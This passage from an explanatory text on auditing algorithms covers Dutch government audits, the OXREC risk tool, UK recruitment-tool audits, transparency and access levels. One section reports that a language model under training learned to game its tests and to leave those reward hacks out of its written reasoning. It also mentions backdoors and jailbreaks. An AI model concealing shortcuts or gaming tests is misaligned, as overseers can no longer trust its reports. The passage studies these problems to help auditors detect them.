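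The theft of applicants' records breaches both privacy and security, but security also covers protecting the algorithm itself. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report of an audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), gives the example of software that assesses pension applications. If too many employees can edit its code, one of them could change how it makes decisions without any personal data leaking.

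An attack that needs no access is hard to classify. A job applicant might discover that certain phrases raise a CV's score and add them in white text that only the software reads. The access logs would look normal. Owotogbe and colleagues would call this a failure of adversarial robustness, which puts it under performance, but a security team might reasonably treat it as a security problem too. In either case, the auditor needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do.

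### Governance and human oversight

The Court of Audit describes governance as the written record of roles, responsibilities and expertise, of how the organisation has weighed the algorithm's risks, and of its agreements with outside parties. Auditors test it mainly through documents and interviews. Governance also includes human oversight, meaning people's ability to check the system's outputs and overrule them, which auditors can test more directly by counting how often staff disagree with the system.

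Probation staff reached the same conclusion as OXREC in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. Staff may have deferred to the tool, or they may have reached the same conclusion on their own from the same facts. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid says it cannot establish what staff would have concluded without the tool.

Its other evidence suggests that staff deferred to OXREC to some extent. Staff heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss. They told the inspectors that they gave OXREC as much weight as their own assessment and sometimes used it to decide doubtful cases, though some said they had to justify their conclusions and could depart from the tool. The inspectors interviewed only five people. A stronger test would be to have staff assess a sample of cases before seeing the score, then record how often they changed their minds.

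Oversight also depends on whether people understand what they are reviewing. In OXREC, the label "high" starts at a 50% risk of general reoffending. In STATIC-99R, which the service used for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, it starts at 19.6%, and staff saw only the label, not the percentage. They could overrule either tool, but might easily have assumed that "high" meant the same level of risk in both.

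### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (May 2022) reports that three of the algorithms passed and six failed. The auditors used documents and interviews to score each government body's controls against a framework with eight questions on governance, 24 on the model and data, 15 on privacy, and a further set on IT management. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one of the most important elements.

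| What the algorithm does | Result | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to addresses | Passed | None |
| Helps municipalities check welfare payments | Passed | None |
| Assesses medical fitness to drive | Passed | None |
| Assesses Covid-19 support for businesses | Failed | IT management |
| Assesses housing benefit | Failed | IT management |
| Assesses state pension applications | Failed | IT management |
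| Forecasts where and when crime is likely (police) | Failed | No bias check, no DPIA, unnecessary data, IT management |
| Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed | Control over the supplier, IT management |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | Control over the supplier, no DPIA, IT management |

All six bodies that failed did not know clearly who could use or change the algorithm and its data. This problem is not specific to AI, and the court had been reporting similar ones in central government for years.

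The two bodies that had outsourced their algorithms also had other problems. The agency responsible for passport photos had no clear agreements with its supplier about the algorithm. It did not know which variables the software used and could not check that the software still worked as intended. The court warned that such a system might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often, but did not find that this had happened.

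The findings on bias also need careful reading, because in most cases the organisations had not checked for bias and the court could not rule it out. The court faulted the police on privacy for collecting nationality data that their calculations did not use. It also faulted them for not checking their forecasts for bias, a check that such data might have helped with.

The court deliberately chose algorithms that affected many people and seemed likely to have problems, so the six failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how many government algorithms would fail. But it left out algorithms that were no longer in use, including a model that selected benefit applications for manual checks. The government had stopped using that model in 2020, and the Dutch data protection authority had found its use of nationality discriminatory. The audit also offers little evidence about advanced AI, because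 seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, including all three that passed, and neither of the two complex ones made decisions automatically.

The responsible state secretary promised to address the shortcomings but accepted assurances from officials that all six algorithms could stay in use in the meantime. Several of the bodies disputed the findings, and the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

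Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit published a wider survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The 70 government organisations surveyed listed 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. NL Times (2024) reports that for 42 of 120 systems, nobody knew whether they performed as expected. The figures are self-reported, and the court noted that the organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

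### Recruitment tools in the UK

The ICO audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024, and published the results in November 2024. The tools searched for candidates, screened applications or scored interviews and games. The audits did not cover generative AI or biometric tools such as emotion detection. The auditors made 296 recommendations and added 42 advisory notes.

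| Category | Usually in order | Recurring problems |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Accuracy tests before launch and after changes | Some tools without proper accuracy tests |
| Fairness | Regular comparisons of selection rates | Guessed gender and ethnicity, filters on protected characteristics, unrepresentative training or test data |
| Privacy | Limits on the data needed to run the tool | Copied profiles, indefinite retention, reuse of candidates' data to train AI |
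| Security | Encryption, threat monitoring, restricted access | Access logs that nobody reviewed, unclear handling of staff who changed jobs |
| Governance | A named person responsible for privacy | Vague contracts, superficial DPIAs, human review without training |

Transparency was a further area of concern, since candidates often did not know how a tool used their information.

Many of the governance problems began with the legal distinction between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which only follows a controller's instructions. Some companies called themselves processors and tried to leave all responsibility to the employers who bought their tools. But a company that trains one central model on candidate data from all its clients makes its own decisions about that data, so the ICO regards it as a controller for that work.

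The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part, but the ICO's accounts of what they did next differ. In its press release, the ICO (2024) says it confirmed that the companies had implemented its recommended actions. In the full report, it says it followed up with certain organisations where significant risks remained, and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations. The full report's account is more cautious and probably safer to rely on.

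All the companies had agreed to the audits, so they may have been better prepared than the rest of the industry. This could partly explain why their security looks much stronger than the Dutch agencies'.

### What frameworks ask and what audits find

The failures found in these audits do not match the priorities in published frameworks. Security is one of the less common qualities in Davis and colleagues' review, yet weak access control was the only failure shared by all six Dutch algorithms that failed. Technical performance is the most common quality, but the 2022 audit found that several organisations had not checked whether their algorithms gave correct answers. It did not report that any of the nine algorithms was giving wrong ones.

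The auditors' methods explain much of this. The Court of Audit and the ICO worked mainly from documents and interviews, which are good for finding missing controls but poor for finding wrong calculations. One of the court's questions is whether the model's quality is documented. For OXREC, the probation service could have answered this with a validation study from a scientific journal, and the swapped formulas would have gone unnoticed. The inspectors found them by reading the code. A document-based audit that finds few performance problems is therefore weak evidence that a system performs well.

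The type of finding may also affect what happens after an audit. The six Dutch algorithms with missing controls stayed in use. But the probation service stopped using its risk assessment tools after the inspectorate showed that OXREC had been producing wrong scores, DutchNews.nl reported. The inspectorate had not studied whether the errors changed anyone's sentence. The service's director thought it very unlikely that they had but could not rule it out.

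An auditor's remit also affects what it finds. The ICO enforces data protection law, so it was likely to find more problems with privacy notices and contracts than with robustness. Adding its recommendations to the Dutch failures would therefore not show which problems are most common in AI systems.

Frameworks can also miss problems that people who work with these systems know well. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications, then asked 128 practitioners to assess them. Their comments led to one addition, on external components and suppliers. Four years earlier, both outsourced algorithms in the Dutch audit had failed on control over their suppliers.

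## Kinds of opacity and the kinds of transparency that answer them

The Dutch inspectors found OXREC's swapped formulas because they could obtain and read its code. Most people affected by an AI system can do neither. A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how or why it produces its outputs. The same system may be opaque to a loan applicant, a bank employee and an auditor, each for a different reason. Transparency, the last of the six common risk categories, covers the information that could help them, but which information each person needs depends on why the system is opaque to them. For example, publishing source code does little for an applicant who cannot program.

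### Where opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company may deliberately keep its system secret. People may lack the technical knowledge to read code. A model that has learned from data may be so complex that even an expert cannot translate its calculations into reasons. Auditors also meet a fourth source of opacity when an organisation has bought a system from a supplier and cannot inspect it.

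| Source | To whom the system is opaque | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | People outside the company | Disclosure to the public, the person affected or a regulator |
| Lack of technical knowledge | Applicants, judges, managers and most staff | Plain explanation |
| Complexity of a learned model | Everyone, including its developers | An interpretable model, or methods that explain a complex one |
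| Dependence on a supplier | The organisation using the system, and anyone who asks it for answers | Documentation passed along the supply chain |

To see secrecy by itself, suppose that SmartLoan replaced its model with a simple scoring formula (the figures are invented):

- 2 points for every €100 of monthly income
- minus 1 point for every €100 of regular monthly expenses
- minus 1 point for every €1,000 of debt
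- minus 10 points for every missed payment in the past year

SmartLoan approves anyone with at least 25 points. Its staff could work out any score by hand, but a rejected applicant who knows neither the points nor the threshold can't tell why she was rejected. She needs SmartLoan to disclose its model. Simplifying it would not help her, because it is already about as simple as a model can be.

Companies usually object that competitors would copy the formula or that applicants would game it. Gaming is a more serious problem for some inputs than for others. Applicants who learn that a missed payment lowers their score by 10 points, and then pay on time, have become better borrowers, but those who learn which phrases raise a CV's score can add them without becoming any better at the job. The risk of copying is a reason not to publish the formula, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a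 regulator in confidence.

If SmartLoan published its code, many applicants still couldn't use the code. They need a plain explanation of which data affected the decision, how much each piece mattered and where to complain. Professionals can need one too, like the Dutch probation staff who saw only the label "high" and not the percentage behind it. An auditor can test an explanation by showing it to a few of its intended readers and asking what they think it means and what they would do next.

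Complexity remains a problem even after a company has disclosed everything and trained everyone. Burrell's example is a spam filter that gives each word in an email a weight. Anyone with access can print all the weights, but the filter adds up many small ones, and the total does not correspond to the reason a person would give, such as recognising a familiar scam.

Large neural networks are much harder to follow. They learn by adjusting numerical weights, often billions of them, and some developers publish the weights of their language models for anyone to download. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside such a model, but nobody, including its developers, can tell why it gave a particular answer just by reading the weights. The developers may still know more than the public about its training data, which many keep secret even when they publish the weights.

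One remedy for complexity is to use an interpretable model, such as the points formula, which a person can follow directly. The other is to keep the complex model and apply an explanation method, a separate procedure that estimates which inputs affected a result, for example by changing them and observing what happens. Explanation methods work on almost any model, but their estimates can be wrong, while the points formula shows exactly how each input affects the result. SmartLoan uses only a handful of well-defined inputs, so a simple formula might predict repayment nearly as well as a complex model, and an auditor can reasonably ask whether the company has compared the two. A simple model of similar accuracy is much less likely to exist for a system that reads free text or images.

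Supplier dependence deserves separate treatment, even though it could count as a form of secrecy. The supplier usually knows things that its customer does not, but it may never have refused to share them. The customer may not have asked for the information in the contract, even though the customer has to answer the people affected. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that the government could become dependent on external suppliers through proprietary rights and the processing of personal data. A year later, its audit of nine algorithms found that one agency did not know which variables its passport-photo software used.

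A bank that buys SmartLoan's software would need to know what data the developer trained it on, which uses it is suitable for, how its error rates differ between groups, and what changed in each new version. If SmartLoan used another company's language model to sort the transactions in bank statements, the bank would depend on two suppliers, and an update to the language model could change loan decisions even if neither SmartLoan nor the bank had changed anything. Documentation can reveal such a dependency, but the bank still has to trust much of what the supplier says. The bank could get some independent evidence by running a fixed set of its own test cases on every new version.

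### Five related terms

Auditors and regulators often use the terms transparency, explainability, interpretability, traceability and auditability loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. Distinguishing between them makes it clearer what an auditor should request.

| Term | Meaning | What an auditor might ask SmartLoan for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The availability of information about a system to those who use, examine or are affected by it | Notices to applicants, instructions for bank staff, a public description of the system |
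| Explainability | The degree to which the reasons for a system's outputs can be stated in terms a person understands | The reasons sent to a sample of rejected applicants, with evidence that they match the calculation |
| Interpretability | The degree to which a person can follow the model's own workings without a separate explanation method | The model itself, and a worked calculation of one applicant's score |
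| Traceability | The degree to which records connect an output to the data, model version and people behind it | The full record of one decision from last year, including the threshold and any manual review |
| Auditability | The degree to which an independent person can get the access and evidence needed to test claims about a system | Test access, logs, interviews with staff and permission to report what they show |

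Other sources define these terms differently. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework associates transparency with what happened in a system, explainability with how it made a decision, and interpretability with why it did so and what the result means to the user. The EU's Assessment List treats traceability and explanation as parts of transparency. An auditor whose scope includes "transparency" should therefore state which of these properties the audit covers, because the client may otherwise expect a test of explanations and receive a review of privacy notices.

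A system can have one of the properties and lack another. The secret points formula is interpretable but not transparent to applicants. A language model with public weights is transparent in one important respect but hardly interpretable. SmartLoan's logs might record that version 3.2 rejected an applicant on 4 March, and which inputs it used, but not the reason. Conversely, SmartLoan might be able to explain every decision it makes today but have overwritten last year's model. An applicant who appeals against an old decision would then get an explanation of a different system.

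Auditability depends on the auditor's access as well as the system. A company can open its records to one auditor and nobody else. It can also publish a great deal and still be hard to audit if it never logged the decisions an auditor would want to sample. Auditability does not always require interpretability, since an auditor can compare approval rates without understanding how the model works.

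### The Dutch cases

In *Understanding algorithms*, the Court of Audit concluded that the algorithms it had audited "were not black boxes". A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings are hidden or not understood. The court had asked all ministries for algorithms and received many dozens. It interviewed officials, studied documents and analysed three of the algorithms in detail.

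Most of the algorithms in use were relatively simple, such as those that sent letters automatically or made an initial selection of benefit applications. The court found no fully self-learning algorithms, by which it meant ones that implement policy without human intervention. Its conclusion is therefore good evidence that auditors with access could analyse ordinary government software. It is weaker evidence about the more innovative systems, some of which already used AI, because the detailed analysis covered only three algorithms and the ministries had supplied the material.

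The conclusion also describes the auditors' position, which citizens did not share. An algorithm that an auditor can analyse may still be opaque to the person whose benefit application it selects. In the same audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the government had designed its use of algorithms around its own interests and took little account of ethics. It called for citizens to be able to understand how the government uses algorithms and to know where to ask questions or object.

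OXREC was not a black box to the inspectors either, yet the swapped formulas had gone unnoticed for years. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), the tool had never accurately predicted the risk of reoffending. The press release reports a wrongly assessed risk in about a quarter of recommendations, slightly more than the 21% of cases the inspectorate calculated for general reoffending.

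Publishing the formulas would not by itself have exposed the swap. A reader could have checked each formula and found nothing wrong, because the mistake was that the software swapped the formula for detained people with the one for everyone else. To find it, someone had to compare the running software with its specification, for instance by calculating a few scores by hand and checking them against the tool's.

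None of the four sources of opacity fully accounts for this failure. They explain why someone who tries to understand a system may fail, but here a proper check would have succeeded and nobody did one. According to DutchNews.nl, Cynthia Liem, a professor at Delft University, told the current affairs programme Nieuwsuur that AI and algorithms "make it very attractive not to think". Her remark fits the evidence that probation staff gave the tool considerable weight. An auditor should therefore ask for records of who last checked the system and how, even when everyone involved could have checked it.

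Organisations under the Dutch justice ministry now publish their algorithms in a national register. A register is a sensible remedy for secrecy, because people can't question a tool they have never heard of. It would help catch an error like OXREC's only if the entries included enough detail for outsiders to reproduce a score, and if somebody did so.

The law may also distinguish between systems in ways that have little to do with who finds them opaque. The Dutch inspection prompted Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues to ask, in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, where traditional statistics ends and artificial intelligence begins under the EU's AI Act, using OXREC as their example. If a conventional statistical formula falls outside the Act, its makers have no duty to document it under Article 13. But a suspect whose risk score appears in a report to the judge needs an explanation just as much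 whether or not the Act applies.

### What a counterfactual explanation leaves out

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the system to give a different output. SmartLoan's message about an extra €500 of monthly income is one. Under the invented points formula, it might go to an applicant with an income of €2,600 a month, expenses of €1,900, debts of €8,000 and one missed payment:

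52 − 19 − 8 − 10 = 15 points

She needs 25. An extra €500 of income would add exactly 10 points, so the message is correct. It is also short, requires no technical knowledge and gives her something to aim for. SmartLoan could produce it without publishing the formula, and could produce a similar message for a complex model, or for a supplier's model it cannot inspect, by changing the inputs until the decision changes. Few other kinds of explanation help with so many sources of opacity at once.

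But the applicant would also have reached 25 points without the missed payment, or with expenses €1,000 lower. SmartLoan chose which of these to mention. If the missed payment was a mistake in her bank's records, the most useful explanation would have mentioned it so that she could correct it, but the message about income sends her looking for a better-paid job.

The message also assumes that everything else stays the same. Suppose she finds that job but spends another €300 a month on travel and childcare. Her score is now 62 − 22 − 8 − 10 = 22, and SmartLoan rejects her again. It could also reject her if it had raised the threshold or retrained the model in the meantime. A company that sends counterfactual explanations should at least say how long they stay valid.

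She also cannot learn from the message whether SmartLoan treated her fairly. If the company required 25 points from women and only 20 from men, the statement about €500 would still be true. She could discover the difference only by comparing her case with other people's, and the message contains nothing about them. It also does not explain why a missed payment should count as much as €500 of income.

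An auditor can check some of this by changing the inputs as the messages describe and rerunning the applications to see whether the promised approvals follow. The auditor could then look for other small changes that would have reversed each decision and see which ones SmartLoan tends to leave out. If the messages nearly always mention income and rarely mention items that applicants could dispute, the explanations are accurate but of limited use to anyone with a mistake in their file.

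### Written reasoning that leaves out shortcuts

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This account is useful to an auditor only to the extent that it includes what actually affected the answer, even though it may seem better than a counterfactual. Developers can also accidentally make it less useful during training.

Google described such a case in its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. The case involved reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid part of the penalty by no longer mentioning shortcuts there.

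*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes three results from the report. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, and features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An auditor who only searched the reasoning for suspicious terms would have concluded that hacks had fallen by more than half, when they had probably risen by about a quarter. If the indicators in the solutions are proportional to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

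In a comparable Google run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. The run and the model were both small, and neither was part of a product, so the percentages do not show how often a released model conceals shortcuts. Even at the end of the penalized run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning would still have caught most of them.

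*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode gives auditors reason to ask the developer whether any training signal, intended or not, acted on the reasoning. They also have reason to compare the reasoning with the finished work, since in this case the solutions contained evidence that the reasoning increasingly left out.

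### Evidence that only the assessor sees

A company can disclose far more to an auditor than to the public. When Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Anthropic gave it access to internal data and documents. Most of the opacity in this case came from Anthropic's secrecy about its research, which affected almost everyone except METR.

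METR and Anthropic had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They include a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

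A reader therefore knows roughly how much of the assessment to take on trust, which is more than an ordinary confidential audit offers. But the reader can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain.

An earlier risk report shows what such access can add. Anthropic published the report in August 2026 and shared a fuller private version with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the two versions said about how much AI had accelerated the company's research. The public version described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too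 low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty about whether the true figure was above or below two. That uncertainty mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

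A UK House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. She wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, and she accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The company's agreement is some reassurance that METR did not misread the data, but it can't replace a check by someone independent of both.

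The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked to see the report in confidence by 11 December. He argued that even if there is a case for not publishing material, it can still be shown to a parliamentary committee. This is a strong argument against the reason Anthropic gave, since competitors would learn nothing from a disclosure that stayed confidential. The company could still worry about leaks, which become more likely as more people read the report.

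However, access might not be enough for the committee. Its members would be reading technical evidence that specialists found ambiguous, so the evidence could remain opaque to them through lack of knowledge even once it was no longer secret. They would probably need their own technical advisers, or a second evaluator who could read the same material and judge whether METR's interpretation was reasonable.

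### Seeing, understanding and control

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, object to the ideal of transparency itself. They argue that people sometimes assume that if they can see a system, they know how it works and can govern it. The article traces the history of this ideal and describes ten of its limitations. One is that transparency can be disconnected from power, so that people learn about a harm but nobody has to respond. Another is that a system may have changed by the time anyone examines what its owner disclosed.

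The cases above give the objection considerable support. The weights of an open language model are public, but no one fully understands them. The government's auditors could understand the algorithms they examined in 2021, but this gave citizens no new way to pursue complaints. An applicant who knows every number in SmartLoan's formula may still have no way to get a wrongly recorded missed payment removed.

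One reply is that information can be necessary for control without being sufficient. The probation service stopped using its tools after the inspectors read OXREC's code and showed what was wrong with it. Without the code, the inspectors would have had a much weaker case. They also needed the expertise to recognise the error and a position that let them tell the probation service to fix the tool quickly or suspend it.

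Defenders of transparency can also answer that the objection applies mainly to general publication. Published information often reaches nobody with the time or authority to use it, but a disclosure to a particular regulator, customer or applicant can be matched to what that person is able to do. Byrne's request is an attempt at such a disclosure. This answer is partly persuasive, but defenders who give it concede much of what Ananny and Crawford say, because most of the benefit then comes from the recipient's powers and skills.

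Regulators can also control a system without seeing inside it. They could require SmartLoan to keep its error rates similar across groups, or forbid automated rejections altogether, and let the model stay secret. They would still need reliable figures on outcomes, so some transparency about results would be necessary even if the model's workings stayed hidden.

Ananny and Crawford still want accountability, and they propose building it by engaging with the limits of transparency. Auditors can do some of this in ordinary fieldwork. At SmartLoan, an auditor could follow a handful of rejected applicants from the explanation they received to the end of any complaint. Suppose one applicant's missed payment was the bank's mistake. The disclosure worked if she understood the explanation, disputed the record and got a new decision. But if she understood it fully and the complaints department had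 no authority to reopen her case, a better explanation would not have helped her.

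## Whether an opaque system can be soundly audited

Auditors often have to judge systems that they do not fully understand. A sceptic could argue that such an audit can never be sound:

1. A sound finding has to hold beyond the cases the auditor tested.
2. To extend a finding to untested cases, the auditor has to know how the system works.
3. If a system is opaque to the auditor, the auditor lacks that knowledge.
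4. The auditor therefore cannot reach a sound finding about an opaque system.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. The first premise is false for many useful audits, and the second is false as stated. The third is often only partly true, because auditors can have different degrees of access to the same system.

### Findings that need no extension

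The first premise is right about assurance. If an auditor reports that SmartLoan's model is fair, readers will assume the finding also applies to next month's applicants. But an auditor who reports a failure needs only evidence of that failure. Suppose the software rejects a woman's application and approves an otherwise identical one from a man every time the two are submitted. Then gender can affect its decisions, however the model works inside.

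Audits of past decisions may not need extending either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses New York's Local Law 144 as a case study of the access auditors need. Under the city's rules, auditors normally calculate impact ratios from historical data, which are records of the hiring tool in use. An auditor who has all of last year's records can calculate last year's ratio exactly.

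The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, was also about past results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, the people it wrongly predicted would reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Neither argument depended on how COMPAS calculated a score. Access to the model's inner workings would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which measure of fairness to use.

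### What testing alone can establish

Statistics provides a reply to the second premise. Suppose an auditor draws *n* cases at random from those a system handles, and the system fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor then works out how high *p* could be before a clean run became improbable, with 5% as the usual limit:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

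If a system passes all *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests, since a system that failed once in every 1,000 cases would pass all 3,000 slightly less than 5% of the time. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the auditor needs about 4,700 tests to support the same claim.

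This calculation uses no information about the inside of the system, so 3,000 clean tests support the same bound for a points formula as for a neural network with billions of weights. Random sampling can therefore provide some of the assurance that the sceptic thinks requires knowledge of the mechanism.

The result is modest, however. OXREC was used roughly 43,500 times a year, so even a failure rate of 0.1% would have meant about 44 faulty assessments, and the bound does not show whose assessments those would be. To support the same bound separately for ten groups of people, an auditor would need 3,000 tests in each group. The auditor also has to recognise a failure. Someone who collected 3,000 OXREC scores from outside might have noticed nothing wrong, because the swapped formulas still produced plausible numbers.

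The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases the auditor sampled. Suppose SmartLoan's software misreads the income of 5% of self-employed applicants and nobody else. If the test sample contains only employees, all 3,000 tests pass and the auditor reports a failure rate of at most 0.1%. If a fifth of real applicants are self-employed, the true rate is 1%, ten times the reported limit.

The tests must also be independent. An auditor who asks a chatbot 30 questions in 100 wordings each has run 3,000 tests, but if the wording makes no difference, they provide only as much evidence as 30 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10%. An average failure rate is also a poor guide to how often attackers will succeed, because they look for inputs that cause failures and use those.

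Even a good sample goes out of date. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the data a system receives can shift after release, users change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and people find new uses for it. A developer can also replace the model. The old test results then apply to a different system or population from the current one.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) state in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. The sampling bound, for example, depends mainly on the assumption that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Knowing the mechanism reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Someone who has SmartLoan's points formula can calculate its decision for any applicant in a recession, but not whether that applicant would repay.

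The second premise is defensible if it is revised to require that the auditor know either how the system works or how its future use relates to the tests. Usually the auditor knows a little of both, and somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. In the earlier hiring example, a tool selected 20 of 50 men and 12 of 40 women, a gap that chance could easily produce. This evidence is too weak to prove either a violation or compliance, so the outcome depends on whether the law presumes that the tool complies or requires the employer to prove it.

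### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, which an auditor can have in various combinations.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Example at SmartLoan |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and observe outputs | Submit invented applications and record the decisions |
| Grey-box | Also see limited internal information | See the predicted probability of repayment behind each decision |
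| White-box | Inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it | Trace how the model combines income and debt |
| Outside-the-box | Use documents, source code, training data, internal test results and help from staff | Read the developers' own test reports and ask who set the threshold |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds. The Netherlands Court of Audit relied mainly on documents and interviews in its 2022 audit, and METR's access to Anthropic's internal data and documents was also largely outside the box. Metaxa's group, by contrast, only asked chatbots questions.

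These distinctions matter for the third premise because white-box access removes secrecy but not complexity. An auditor who has the weights can still do things that are impossible through a chat window, even without understanding the model as a whole.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors depend too heavily on guessing which inputs to try. Ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. The auditor cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that the company might later remove.

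An auditor with white-box access can search for failures far more efficiently by using gradients, which measure how small changes in an input would affect the output. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether dangerous abilities return. With outside-the-box access, the auditor can see what the developer has already tested and look elsewhere.

Internal evidence might even support a claim that a model does not behave in a certain way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If no method could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. In practice, an auditor could show only that the methods tried so far had not found this information.

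An experiment on bias gives the case some support. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) simulated the use of language models in credit scoring, criminal trials, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They identified a pattern of internal activity that tracks a protected attribute such as gender, removed explicit references to the attribute from the text, and then strengthened or weakened the pattern to see whether the decision changed. The decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where the standard black-box test, which changes words in the text, suggested little or no bias.

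The study is weaker evidence for requiring white-box access than it first appears. Cyberey and colleagues checked the result with a second black-box test, which altered the text differently and also revealed bias. An auditor without internal access could therefore have found the problem by choosing a better test, although the internal method gave a reason to look for one. Changing a model's internal activity also creates conditions that no real applicant would, so the size of the effect does not show how many people would get a different decision.

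### Cost, security and trade secrets

Companies object that wider access could leak trade secrets or help attackers. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards such as having auditors run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality rules, as nuclear inspectors and financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues also argue that auditors may pose less risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. But they admit that designing a secure and flexible interface is an open problem, since some combinations of internal data could let someone reconstruct the model.

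The safeguards do less to reduce cost. Cen and Alur, who think auditors should have black-box access at minimum, emphasise that one standard black-box test works on many different systems and still works when the model changes. A white-box audit needs specialists who adapt their methods to each system. For thousands of fairly similar hiring tools, a city would probably learn more from cheap tests of all of them than from deep inspections of a few. Deep inspections are easier to justify for a handful of very capable models that millions of people use.

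The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more than such tests. Casper and colleagues want deeper access where the stakes call for closer scrutiny. Diakopoulos adds that an auditor may need access from several companies at once. If SmartLoan used another firm's language model, SmartLoan's consent alone would not give the auditor access to that model.

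### Explaining a flaw that nobody suspects

More access is useful only if the auditor can recognise a flaw in what it reveals. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training image models to rely on shortcuts. In a set of hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of every child who had not reached puberty, so the model could use the tag to estimate age. Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding its shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class.

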